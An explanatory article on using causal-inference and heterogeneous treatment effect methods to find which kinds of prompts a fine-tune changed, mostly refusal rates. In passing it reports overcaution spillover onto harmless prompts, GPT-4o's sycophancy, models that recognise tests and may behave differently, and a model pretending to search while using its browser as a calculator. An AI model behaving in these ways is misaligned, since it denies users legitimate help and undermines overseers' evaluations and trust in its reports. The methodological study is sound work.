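# Finding where a fine-tune changed a model's behavior with heterogeneous treatment effect methods

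## A fine-tune as a treatment, and prompts as the units treated

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples, to change how it behaves. A company might fine-tune a model to improve its medical knowledge or to make it refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning often affects more of the model's behavior than the developer intended. A model trained to refuse one sort of request may start refusing similar ones, and the developer can easily miss this because they had no reason to test those requests.

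Medical statisticians, economists and people who run A/B tests (experiments that show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users) have long worked on a similar problem. A drug or a discount affects some people strongly and others hardly at all, and they want to know who is in which group. They use heterogeneous treatment effect methods, where "heterogeneous" means that the effect differs from one unit to the next. Applied to language models, the fine-tune is the treatment, like a drug, and each prompt is a unit, like a patient. The *base model* is the model before the fine-tune under study, whatever training it had earlier, and the *fine-tuned model* is the model afterwards. Researchers have tested the parts of this approach more than the whole. For example, *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) searches for places where two populations differ, but in tabular data.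 No published study seems to have run a causal forest, one of the best-known of these methods, on a base model and its fine-tune.

AI researchers use "model diffing" to mean comparing a model with its predecessor. *Model Diffing*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that the phrase can also refer specifically to changes inside the network. The methods here need only the models' responses.

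### Why a narrow fine-tune spreads

The simplest kind of fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and target responses. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each target response more probable. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment made for one prompt also shifts the output on others.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this with refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate on prompts that only look harmful, such as one asking how to kill (stop) a Python process, also rose above 20%. They attribute this spillover to the two kinds of prompts having similar gradients throughout training. A prompt's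 gradient is the direction in which training on that prompt would push the parameters, and a training step on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) mainly attributes the spillover to wording, because harmful training prompts contain many innocent phrases and the model learns to refuse in response to those too.

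Some side effects appear far from the training data, although both accounts lead one to expect trouble near it. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code made models broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding, as *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) recounts, and that fine-tuning on outdated bird names brought out something like a nineteenth-century persona. Researchers have theories about which datasets cause such effects, but testing them takes more examples than currently exist, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). A developer who wants to know where a fine-tune changed behavior therefore has to measure the changes.

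### Potential outcomes and conditional effects

Measuring starts with an *outcome*, a number scored on a response. The outcome in most of what follows is refusal: 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the standard way to reason about treatments, which he credits chiefly to the statistician Donald Rubin. Every unit has two potential outcomes, one that it would show under the treatment and one that it would show under the control. For a prompt, write Y(1) for the outcome from the fine-tuned model and Y(0) for the outcome from the base model. The *change score* is their difference:

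D = Y(1) − Y(0)

With refusal as the outcome, D is 1 when only the fine-tuned model refuses, −1 when only the base model does, and 0 when they agree. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. If the fine-tuned model refuses 25% of medical questions, we need the base model's refusal rate on the same questions to calculate the fine-tune's effect.

The *average effect* is the mean of D over all prompts in the population studied, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It depends on the prompts as much as on the models, so the same two models will show a large average effect on a test set full of weapons requests and a tiny one on ordinary traffic.

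The *conditional effect* is the same mean, taken only over prompts of one kind:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X stands for the prompt's *descriptors*, which are properties fixed before either model answers. They include the prompt's topic, its length, and its embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The length of the *response* is not a descriptor, since the fine-tune may have altered it. Wager and Athey (2017) estimate this τ(x) in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. The literature usually calls τ(x) the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE.

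A *region* (a subgroup or slice in other literatures) is a set of prompts defined by descriptors, such as "questions about medicine doses, under fifty words". Its effect is the mean of D over those prompts. A list of prompts on which the two models happened to disagree is not a region, because it provides no rule for deciding whether a new prompt belongs.

The analysis can only detect differences in the effect that are related to the descriptors the analyst recorded. Suppose a fine-tune affects only medical questions, and medical questions are equally common among short and long prompts. If length is the only descriptor, τ(x) is the same for every length, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the fine-tune affected all prompts equally.

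### How a small average hides a large change

In a hypothetical example used throughout, a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, then runs 10,000 prompts through both the original and the fine-tuned model. Of these prompts, 2% are weapons requests and 4% are innocent questions about medicine doses and household chemicals, which share some vocabulary with the weapons requests.

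| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Refusals, base model | Refusals, fine-tuned model | Effect | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 200 | 120 (60%) | 190 (95%) | +35 points | 70 |
| Medicine doses and household chemicals | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 (25%) | +20 points | 80 |
| Everything else | 9,400 | 188 (2%) | 188 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 328 (3.28%) | 478 (4.78%) | +1.50 points | 150 |

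The overall refusal rate rises from 3.28% to 4.78%. A reviewer who sees only that figure will probably approve the fine-tune, since a fine-tune against weapons requests should produce a small rise in refusals. But 80 of the 150 extra refusals (53%) come from the medicine and chemicals questions. The fine-tuned model refuses one in four of these questions, up from one in twenty for the base model.

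The average effect is the sum of each region's share of the prompts times its effect, or 0.02 × 35 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.94 × 0 = 1.5 points. A region with a 4% share has to change by 25 points to move the average by one point. More data of the same kind would not help the reviewer, because it would only estimate the same uninformative average more precisely. If the models' draws are independent, the standard error is already only about 0.23 points.

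Real fine-tunes can affect untargeted prompts much more than this. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Refusals of the targeted prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe prompts worded to look dangerous, refusals of the safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Ordinary traffic contains few prompts like these, so an average over it would barely reflect the increase.

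The invented example makes the problem look easier than it can be, because all its changes go in the same direction, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned models on medicine or law and then tested them on questions from other fields, mostly multiple choice. Net accuracy outside the training field moved by at most 1.3 points, but between 7% and 13% of the answers there switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One medical fine-tune raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points and changed 9.9% of the answers.

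The cancellation can be exact. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares models with copies compressed to save memory. Compression is a different intervention from fine-tuning, but its gains and losses can cancel in the same way. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the copy had the same accuracy as the original, and in half of those the two versions differed on more than 7% of questions. In the most extreme case, about a third of the answers changed, with 17.17% going from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. That test had only 198 questions, which made a tie more likely by chance.

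Live experiments usually rely on averages too. Shi and co-authors (2018), at Snap, argued that the most common A/B testing framework cannot detect differences in how kinds of users respond because it is based on the average effect. In 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, that is, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. This is weaker evidence that averages hide differences, since the model may have been sycophantic on all kinds of prompts and the tests may have measured the wrong thing.

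### Both models can answer the same prompt

In medicine, nobody can fill in both outcome columns of a table like the one above for the same patients. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but no one will ever know that. It is impossible to observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

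Holland describes two ways around this problem. The statistical approach is to treat some units at random, leave others untreated, and compare the two groups' means, which gives the average effect but not individual effects. The approach he calls scientific compares the same unit without and then with the treatment, as people do when they flick a light switch and conclude that it changed the light in the room. Holland states the assumptions this requires. The response under the control must not depend on when it is measured (temporal stability), and measuring it must not alter the later response to the treatment (causal transience).

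Medical researchers can seldom observe the same patient under two treatments from the same starting point. The cross-over trial comes closest, by giving each patient both treatments in turn. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends it only where the condition stays stable and the treatment's effect disappears soon after it stops, and most such trials leave a "washout period" between treatments. Marketers have the same difficulty, because they can't observe how a customer who has already seen a discount would have behaved without it.

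Two language models with fixed parameters behave much more like the light switch. Running a prompt through the base model doesn't affect the fine-tuned model, and the order in which they run makes no difference. This requires that every request start a new conversation, which rules out a product that remembers earlier chats, and that nobody change either model midway. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same property in economics. The study had a GPT model play respondents to a Bank of England survey, with and without current inflation figures in the prompt, and subtracted one answer from the other. This is the same subtraction, with a piece of text as the treatment instead of a fine-tune.

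In the *paired design*, both models answer every prompt. (A *split-traffic design* sends each prompt or user at random to one of the two models, which brings back the Fundamental Problem.) Wager and Athey explain that because only one potential outcome is ever observed for each unit, an analyst cannot train a machine learning method directly on the differences Y(1) − Y(0), and in general cannot check the resulting estimates against a test set. An analyst using the paired design can do both, because both models' answers to each prompt are observed.

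The remaining problem is sampling noise. A language model draws each response from a probability distribution, a fact central to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose the base model refuses a question about a medicine dose with probability 5% and the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 25%. The true effect on that prompt is 20 points. One response from each model gives a change score of 1, 0 or −1, and most often 0. Twenty responses from each give an estimate with a standard error of about 11 points, and a hundred reduce it to about 5. Only cost limits the number of responses. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes drawing additional responses to a stored query, and notes that this is practical because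 providers have kept many older models available for a time.

Some noise remains even when a model always chooses its most probable word. Usama and Qadir found that grouping open-ended chat requests differently for processing changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses, because the grouping affects how the arithmetic is rounded.

### What stays hard

An analyst with real data does not have the left-hand column of the table. They have 10,000 prompts with a change score each, and must first search for the regions. If every prompt of a given kind has the refusal probability in the table and each model answers once, the two models will disagree on about 560 prompts. About 368 of those will come from "everything else", where the fine-tune did nothing, so an analyst who read the disagreements one by one would mostly be reading noise. Drawing the boundary badly can also dilute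 the effect. If the analyst lumps the 400 affected questions together with 1,600 unaffected ones about health in general, the average effect drops from 20 points to 4.

Searching many regions produces false findings. An analyst who tests 200 regions where the fine-tune changed nothing, each at the usual 5% level, should expect about ten to look affected. Wager and Athey describe the worry that researchers will keep looking for subgroups and report only the extreme ones. Clinical trial protocols address this by naming the subgroups in advance, which Wager and Athey say makes strong but unexpected effects hard to discover. That is a serious drawback for fine-tuning, because the developer is looking for unexpected effects.

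Someone then has to describe the region. A search might return the weapons requests and the medicine questions together, as one region of 600 prompts with a rise of 25 points. That figure is correct, but a developer who labels the region "dangerous substances" will think the fine-tune worked as planned. Reading the prompts would show that two thirds of them are harmless. Language models can help with the reading, and can also propose descriptions of how two models' responses differ before any search begins, but even a plausible label has to be checked against the prompts in the region.

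## Choosing the prompts, the outcome and the descriptors

Before searching, the developer in the weapons example decides which prompts to run, whether both models answer each one, how to score a response, and which properties of a prompt to record. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to fix later, because no search method can find a region that the sample missed or that the descriptors cannot express.

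### Which prompts to run

Most developers care about the prompts that users will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled these directly by taking ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and having an unreleased model write the next response. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave.

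Models can also often recognize artificial prompts. When Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real traffic. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a change measured on test prompts may not appear in real use.

Researchers outside the large companies have no such logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public set of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The misbehavior rates they measured on about 100,000 of these correlated fairly well with the rates in production (r = 0.65), but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. This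 is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat would therefore be a poor choice for studying a fine-tune of a coding agent.

Even a representative sample can miss a region. If the region makes up a share p of the population and the developer draws n prompts independently, the chance that none comes from the region is (1 − p)ⁿ.

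| Region's share of prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

The developer needs about 3/p prompts to reduce the chance of missing the behavior entirely to 5%. Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 therefore had a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a misbehavior that occurs in 0.003% of responses. Evaluation sets are usually far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions of queries a day.

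A sample can include prompts from a region but too few to show that the region changed. A region with a 0.1% share supplies about ten of 10,000 prompts. If its refusal rate rose from 5% to 25%, as the rate did for the medicine and chemicals questions (the "dose questions" from here on), the developer would expect two extra refusals, and the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

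Stratified sampling helps when the developer already suspects a region. They draw extra prompts from it, which gives a precise estimate there, and then weight each stratum by its real share when computing an average. Without the weights, a sample that is half dose questions would count them about twelve times too heavily, since they make up 4% of the traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for rare failures that uniform sampling would miss. But it can't help with a region that nobody thought of, so most of the budget for an open-ended search should probably go to a uniform sample. (Auditing agents that write their own prompts can reach unusual regions, but their prompts represent no particular population.)

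Enriching the sample with prompts that the base model has refused before creates a false effect if the developer also keeps the old responses as the base model's outcomes. The base model refused 20 of the 400 dose questions. If every question has the same 5% chance of a refusal, running those 20 again would produce about one refusal, so a fine-tune that changed nothing would seem to have cut refusals from 100% to 5%. The developer can avoid this by collecting new responses from the base model.

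Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Likewise, if a developer fills each of ten templates with twenty drug names and the models react mainly to the template, the 200 prompts provide little more information than ten would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between scores in the same group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a statistical model with one random term per group gives the same correction if the groups are about equally redundant.

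### Paired and split-traffic designs

Suppose the developer has 200 dose questions, and the base model refuses each one with probability 5% and the fine-tuned model with probability 25%, independently. In the paired design, each model answers all 200 once. The variance of a single change score is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.235, so the standard error of the estimated effect is √(0.235/200), or 3.4 points. In a split-traffic design, 100 questions go to each model, and the standard error is √(0.235/100), or 4.8 points.

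This comparison flatters the paired design a little, because it used 400 responses and the split-traffic design used 200. If the developer could find another 200 questions and send 200 to each model, the standard error would again be 3.4 points. With equal numbers of responses, pairing helps only if the two models tend to refuse the same questions. Miller gives the relation:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(x₀, x₁)/n

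Here x₀ and x₁ are the two models' refusal probabilities on a prompt, and n is the number of prompts each model answers. The covariance is zero in the calculation above because every prompt has the same probabilities, but real prompts differ. Suppose half of them sound alarming, with refusal probabilities of 10% and 50%, and neither model refuses the other half. The averages are still 5% and 25%, but the covariance is now 0.0125, and the paired standard error drops from 3.4 points to 3.2.

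The gain from pairing is small because most of the variance comes from randomness in single responses, which pairing doesn't reduce. If each model answered every question many times, the standard error would approach 1.4 points with pairing and 1.8 without. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 6 points without pairing, 4 points with pairing, and 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

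Pairing is still the better default for finding regions. Only pairing gives a change score for each prompt, and generating a second response is easier than finding another prompt from a rare region.

A developer cannot use replay for everything, though. In a real conversation the user reacts to the one response they see, so by the second message the two models are no longer answering the same prompt. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this with a "single-turn approximation", which keeps the earlier conversation fixed and replaces only the next response. They report that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. A developer also cannot learn from a replay whether a real user would have complained, followed the advice or come back the next day. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses such reactions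 to find misbehavior that testing before release had missed.

For outcomes like these, the developer has to split the traffic between the models. If the product remembers earlier chats, they should assign each user, rather than each prompt, to a model and treat each user as a cluster. They can describe a conversation by its first message or by what the user did before the test began, but not by later messages, because the assigned model influenced them.

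OpenAI ran a split-traffic test before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. It gave candidate models to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

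The fault lay in the outcomes, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the randomization failed. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained for. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy without live users by scoring both models' answers to the same stored prompts. But only a longer live test could measure how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its first post on the rollback, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI said it had not fully considered those changes and had relied too much on short-term feedback.

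### Scoring the responses

A simple way to score refusals is to look for stock phrases such as "I am sorry, but". This misses polite evasions, so developers often use another language model, called a judge, to label each response. Judges make mistakes, and how these affect a comparison depends on whether they are the same for both models.

Let q₁ be the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals (its sensitivity), and q₀ the share of real answers that it labels as answers (its specificity). If a model truly refuses a share θ of prompts, the judge will on average report

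(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the last term cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other, and the effect shrinks by the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would report refusal rates of 9.25% and 26.25% on the dose questions. The measured effect is 17 points instead of 20. That is tolerable, because the judge would still report no effect where there is none.

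Error rates that differ between the two models are much worse. Suppose the fine-tuned model now opens its answers with a safety warning, and the judge mislabels 15% of its non-refusals as refusals, up from 5%. On the prompts outside the two affected groups, where both models actually refuse 2% of the time, the measured refusal rate would be 6.7% for the base model and 16.5% for the fine-tuned one. A search would find a region with an effect of almost 10 points, although the fine-tune had changed only the style there.

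*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the sign reversed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. If the developer knows q₀ and q₁, solving the equation above for θ corrects the bias. They can estimate both rates by having people label some of the responses. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, the correction increased the error and put Gemma 33 points behind. The best method Fiedler tried used separate labels for each model. It recovered the right sign but overestimated the gap.

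These were two unrelated models, and a judge's errors will probably differ less between a model and its fine-tune. Still, the developer should have people label responses from both. Error rates may also vary between regions, for instance if medical answers come with more warnings. In a typical case from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 labeled responses to estimate one model's rate with an interval 10 points wide. Few developers could label that many responses for every region a search proposes, so it makes sense to label only for the regions they intend to report.

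The developer must also decide whether the direction of a change matters. The change score D is signed, so opposite changes within a region cancel. Scoring any disagreement as 1 avoids this, but then random variation no longer cancels either. For example, two copies of the same model that each refuse a prompt half the time will disagree on it half the time. A search for disagreement would therefore mostly turn up prompts on which the base model's responses already varied.

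Suppose the base model refuses a prompt with probability p and the fine-tuned model with probability q. An exact correction starts with the probability that one model's response is a refusal and the other's isn't, then subtracts the average probability of such a mismatch between two responses from the same model. The result is (p − q)². For a dose question this is 0.275 − 0.235 = 0.04, the square of a 20-point difference in refusal rate. Because the result can't be negative, opposite changes within a region add up instead of cancelling. The correction requires at least two responses from each model to every prompt.

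If the first token (a word or piece of a word) determines the outcome, as in a multiple-choice test, the developer can avoid sampling noise by reading the token's probability from the model instead of sampling responses. Miller recommends this, but it doesn't work for models that reason before answering. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that measures based on probabilities detected changes far better than counts of flipped answers. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the most probable answer, so there is no flip to count. The experiments edited the prompt and kept the model fixed, but a count of flips would miss small shifts after a fine-tune for the same reason.

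TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, goes further inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running list of numbers called the hidden state. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run a prompt through the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, also compute what the same layer of the original model would have added to that hidden state. The original layer's output is the pre-training component, and whatever the fine-tuned layer adds beyond it is the fine-tuning component. They sum each component over the layers at the last token of the prompt, and then compare sizes:

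TuCo = ‖fine-tuning sum‖ / (‖pre-training sum‖ + ‖fine-tuning sum‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. They computed it for chat models and the pre-trained models those were made from, and it was generally lower on ordinary web text than on chat prompts. It was also lower on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and usually lowest on the jailbreaks that worked.

TuCo is attractive as an outcome for finding regions because it gives every prompt a score without any sampling. But it requires the weights of both models, and it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish more refusals from fewer. It can also change when the response does not. On prompts that contained many example refusals before a harmless question, TuCo kept rising as Nuti and colleagues added examples, even after the model was consistently refusing. It is therefore better suited to a first screening of prompts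 than to supporting a claim about behavior.

With sampled responses, the remaining choice is how many to draw. If K is the number of responses per prompt, the variance of a model's average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

where x is the model's true rate on a prompt and σ² is the variance of a single response. Repetition shrinks only the second term, and more prompts shrink both. In Miller's example, where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response to two cuts the variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are at least as good as repeats, and they also reduce the chance of missing a region. A developer might therefore start with one response per model to many prompts and save repeated sampling for regions where prompts are scarce.

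Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token. If a fine-tune raises the refusal rate on a dose question from 5% to 25%, both models are still most likely to answer, and at temperature zero both would probably do so. The data would then miss the effect, even though the fine-tuned model refuses one user in four in ordinary use.

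### What to record about each prompt

The easiest descriptors to obtain are metadata, such as the prompt's length, its language, the product it came from and the number of earlier messages. They are exact, but a fine-tune's side effects are more likely to depend on a prompt's meaning than on its length.

A language model can tag prompts by meaning, answering questions the developer writes, such as "Does this prompt ask about a dose?", for every prompt. The resulting regions are easy to understand, but tagging errors leave out some prompts that belong and include others that don't. If the tagger recognizes 360 of the 400 dose questions and wrongly includes 94 everyday prompts, the region's average effect falls from 20 points to about 16. The greater limitation is that someone has to think of the right question to ask.

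With embeddings, the developer doesn't have to anticipate which topics matter, because prompts about medicine will have similar embeddings whether or not anyone thought of medicine. But an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the developer can't interpret a region defined by a cutoff on the 212th. Distances also become less useful as the number of dimensions grows, since all pairs of texts end up roughly equally far apart.

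One compromise is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an embedding into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero numbers, called active features, often correspond to themes that a person can name by reading the texts that share them. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) tests such features on a different problem, confounding, in which a text's topic influences both who receives a treatment and the outcome. In one simulation with a true effect of 2, a standard estimator was off by 0.05 with sparse features and by 0.19 with the embeddings. The results were mixed when each text had several topics. The paired design doesn't have this problem, because both models answer every prompt, but the study is still some evidence that sparse features keep useful information about topics in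 a form that people can inspect.

The base model's confidence is another promising descriptor. A small shift from training will more easily change the response to a prompt that the base model already refuses 40% of the time than to one it never refuses. The developer has to measure confidence with token probabilities or a separate set of responses, because reusing the base responses that enter D can create false effects. Suppose both models refuse each of a set of prompts half the time, and the developer groups the prompts by whether the base model refused in those same responses. The fine-tune will seem to have lowered refusals by 50 points on the prompts the base model refused and raised them by 50 points on the prompts it answered.

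No descriptor may be computed from the fine-tuned model's response. The fine-tune had no effect on 9,400 of the prompts, and each model refuses 2% of them. Suppose that the fine-tuned model's 188 refusals are all short, and that 184 of its other answers are short too. The region of prompts with short responses then contains 372 prompts, and the fine-tuned model refused 51% of them. If the base model's refusals are independent of the fine-tuned model's, it would have refused about 2%. The developer would report an effect of almost 49 percentage points on prompts where the true effect is zero.

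It is easy to overlook that a descriptor depends on the fine-tuned model. A tagger that is given the response along with the prompt will produce contaminated tags. TuCo takes only the prompt as input, but computing it requires running the fine-tuned model, so it can be an outcome but not a descriptor. A rule based on TuCo would also be useless for prediction, since nobody could tell whether a new prompt belongs to the region before running the fine-tuned model on it. Zhong and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for their setting, that every text must come before the treatment.

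### Comparing a model with itself

Before trusting any difference, the developer should run the base model twice on the same prompts, label one set of responses "fine-tuned", and put both sets through the whole analysis, including the judge and the search. Any region the search finds is a false positive, and the amount of change it shows is the noise floor.

Yang and colleagues show how misleading a result can be without such a comparison. A model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without altering its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant, though the first figure alone would have looked like evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues argue that any edit combines the change being studied with incidental changes in wording. A fine-tune similarly combines the content of the training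 examples with the effects of further training in general. To separate these, a developer could train another copy of the base model for the same number of steps on neutral examples and use it as a placebo.

A self-comparison also guards against differences in how the responses were produced. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment and compared the new responses with the originals. Although the model was the same, the rates of some kinds of misbehavior were far apart, mainly because the two environments differed. These differences also seem to explain their largest forecasting error. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. A developer who compares the base model's old logged responses with new responses from the fine-tuned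 model could mistake such a gap for an effect of the fine-tune, so both models should run with the same system prompt, sampling settings and tools.

We can't tell from any of this what would happen if the developer trained the model again. Fine-tuning involves chance, mainly in the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, and a number called the random seed controls both. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained each of several models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found large differences in accuracy between seeds on many language tasks.

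Whether a developer needs to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint (a saved version of the model) needs to test only that checkpoint. But a claim about the recipe, such as "training on these weapons refusals makes models refuse questions about medicine", covers all the checkpoints the recipe could produce, so testing one checkpoint gives a sample of one. If the effect on dose questions varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over three seeds has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, however many prompts the developer runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated its fine-tuning with three seeds before attributing any bias to the training data, and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because training large models is expensive.

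## Estimating the change for each kind of prompt with meta-learners

The developer now has a change score D and a set of descriptors for each prompt, and wants to estimate the conditional effect τ(x). Averaging D separately for every combination of descriptors becomes impractical as the number of descriptors grows. Ten yes-or-no descriptors make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 prompts would supply only about ten for each. Prediction methods such as regressions, random forests and neural networks avoid this problem by using data from similar prompts, but they predict outcomes, and τ(x) is a difference between two expected outcomes. A *meta-learner* is a procedure for estimating τ(x) using any prediction method, which is then called the *base learner*.

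### Predicting the change score directly

With paired data, a developer can estimate τ(x) in one step, by training the base learner to predict D from the descriptors. A method that minimizes squared error estimates the mean of its target at each x, and the mean of D at x is τ(x) by definition. Paired data makes it possible to run a regression that *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) mentions as an option if individual effects were observable. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) calls this regression an "oracle" and uses it as the ideal benchmark for other estimators.

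The base learner has to minimize squared error, because minimizing absolute error would give the median instead of the mean. On a dose question, with refusal rates of 5% and 25%, independent responses from the two models agree 72.5% of the time. The median change is therefore 0, and the developer would miss the 20-point difference.

Most base learners also use regularization, which pulls the fit toward a simpler one to avoid fitting noise. When the target is D, the simpler fit is usually one with the same effect on every prompt. That is a sensible default when the fine-tune doesn't change behavior on most prompts, but it also pulls a real effect in a small region toward the average. Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026) note in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* that effects are typically smoother than outcomes and depend on fewer descriptors,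 so an analyst who models the effect directly can regularize it more strongly.

### How subtracting two fits invents differences

A developer might instead predict each model's refusals separately and subtract. Künzel and colleagues call this the T-learner, with T for "two":

1. Train μ̂₀(x) to predict the base model's outcomes.
2. Train μ̂₁(x) to predict the fine-tuned model's outcomes.
3. Estimate the effect as τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

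This approach shows the two refusal rates as well as the change. With ordinary least squares on paired data, subtracting the two sets of coefficients gives exactly the same answer as regressing the difference D, because the coefficients are linear in the outcomes.

Regularization breaks this equivalence. Suppose the fine-tune changed nothing, and both models refuse questions that mention a drug 6 points more often than other questions. The lasso is a regression that shrinks coefficients toward zero, and the amount depends on a penalty that the developer normally tunes separately for each fit. If the lasso shrinks the base model's coefficient to 5 points and the fine-tuned model's to 2, the T-learner will estimate that the fine-tune lowered refusals on drug questions by 3 points. In a regression of D, the coefficient is 6 − 6 = 0 before any shrinkage, and the lasso leaves it at zero. *Quasi-Oracle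 Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes how shrinking two fits toward zero separately can push their difference away from zero.

Decision trees can make a similar error. If both models refuse short questions more often, one tree might put the cutoff at 40 words and the other at 50. The T-learner would then find a false effect on questions of 40 to 50 words. Such false effects tend to appear where refusal rates vary most, which is also where a developer would expect a real change.

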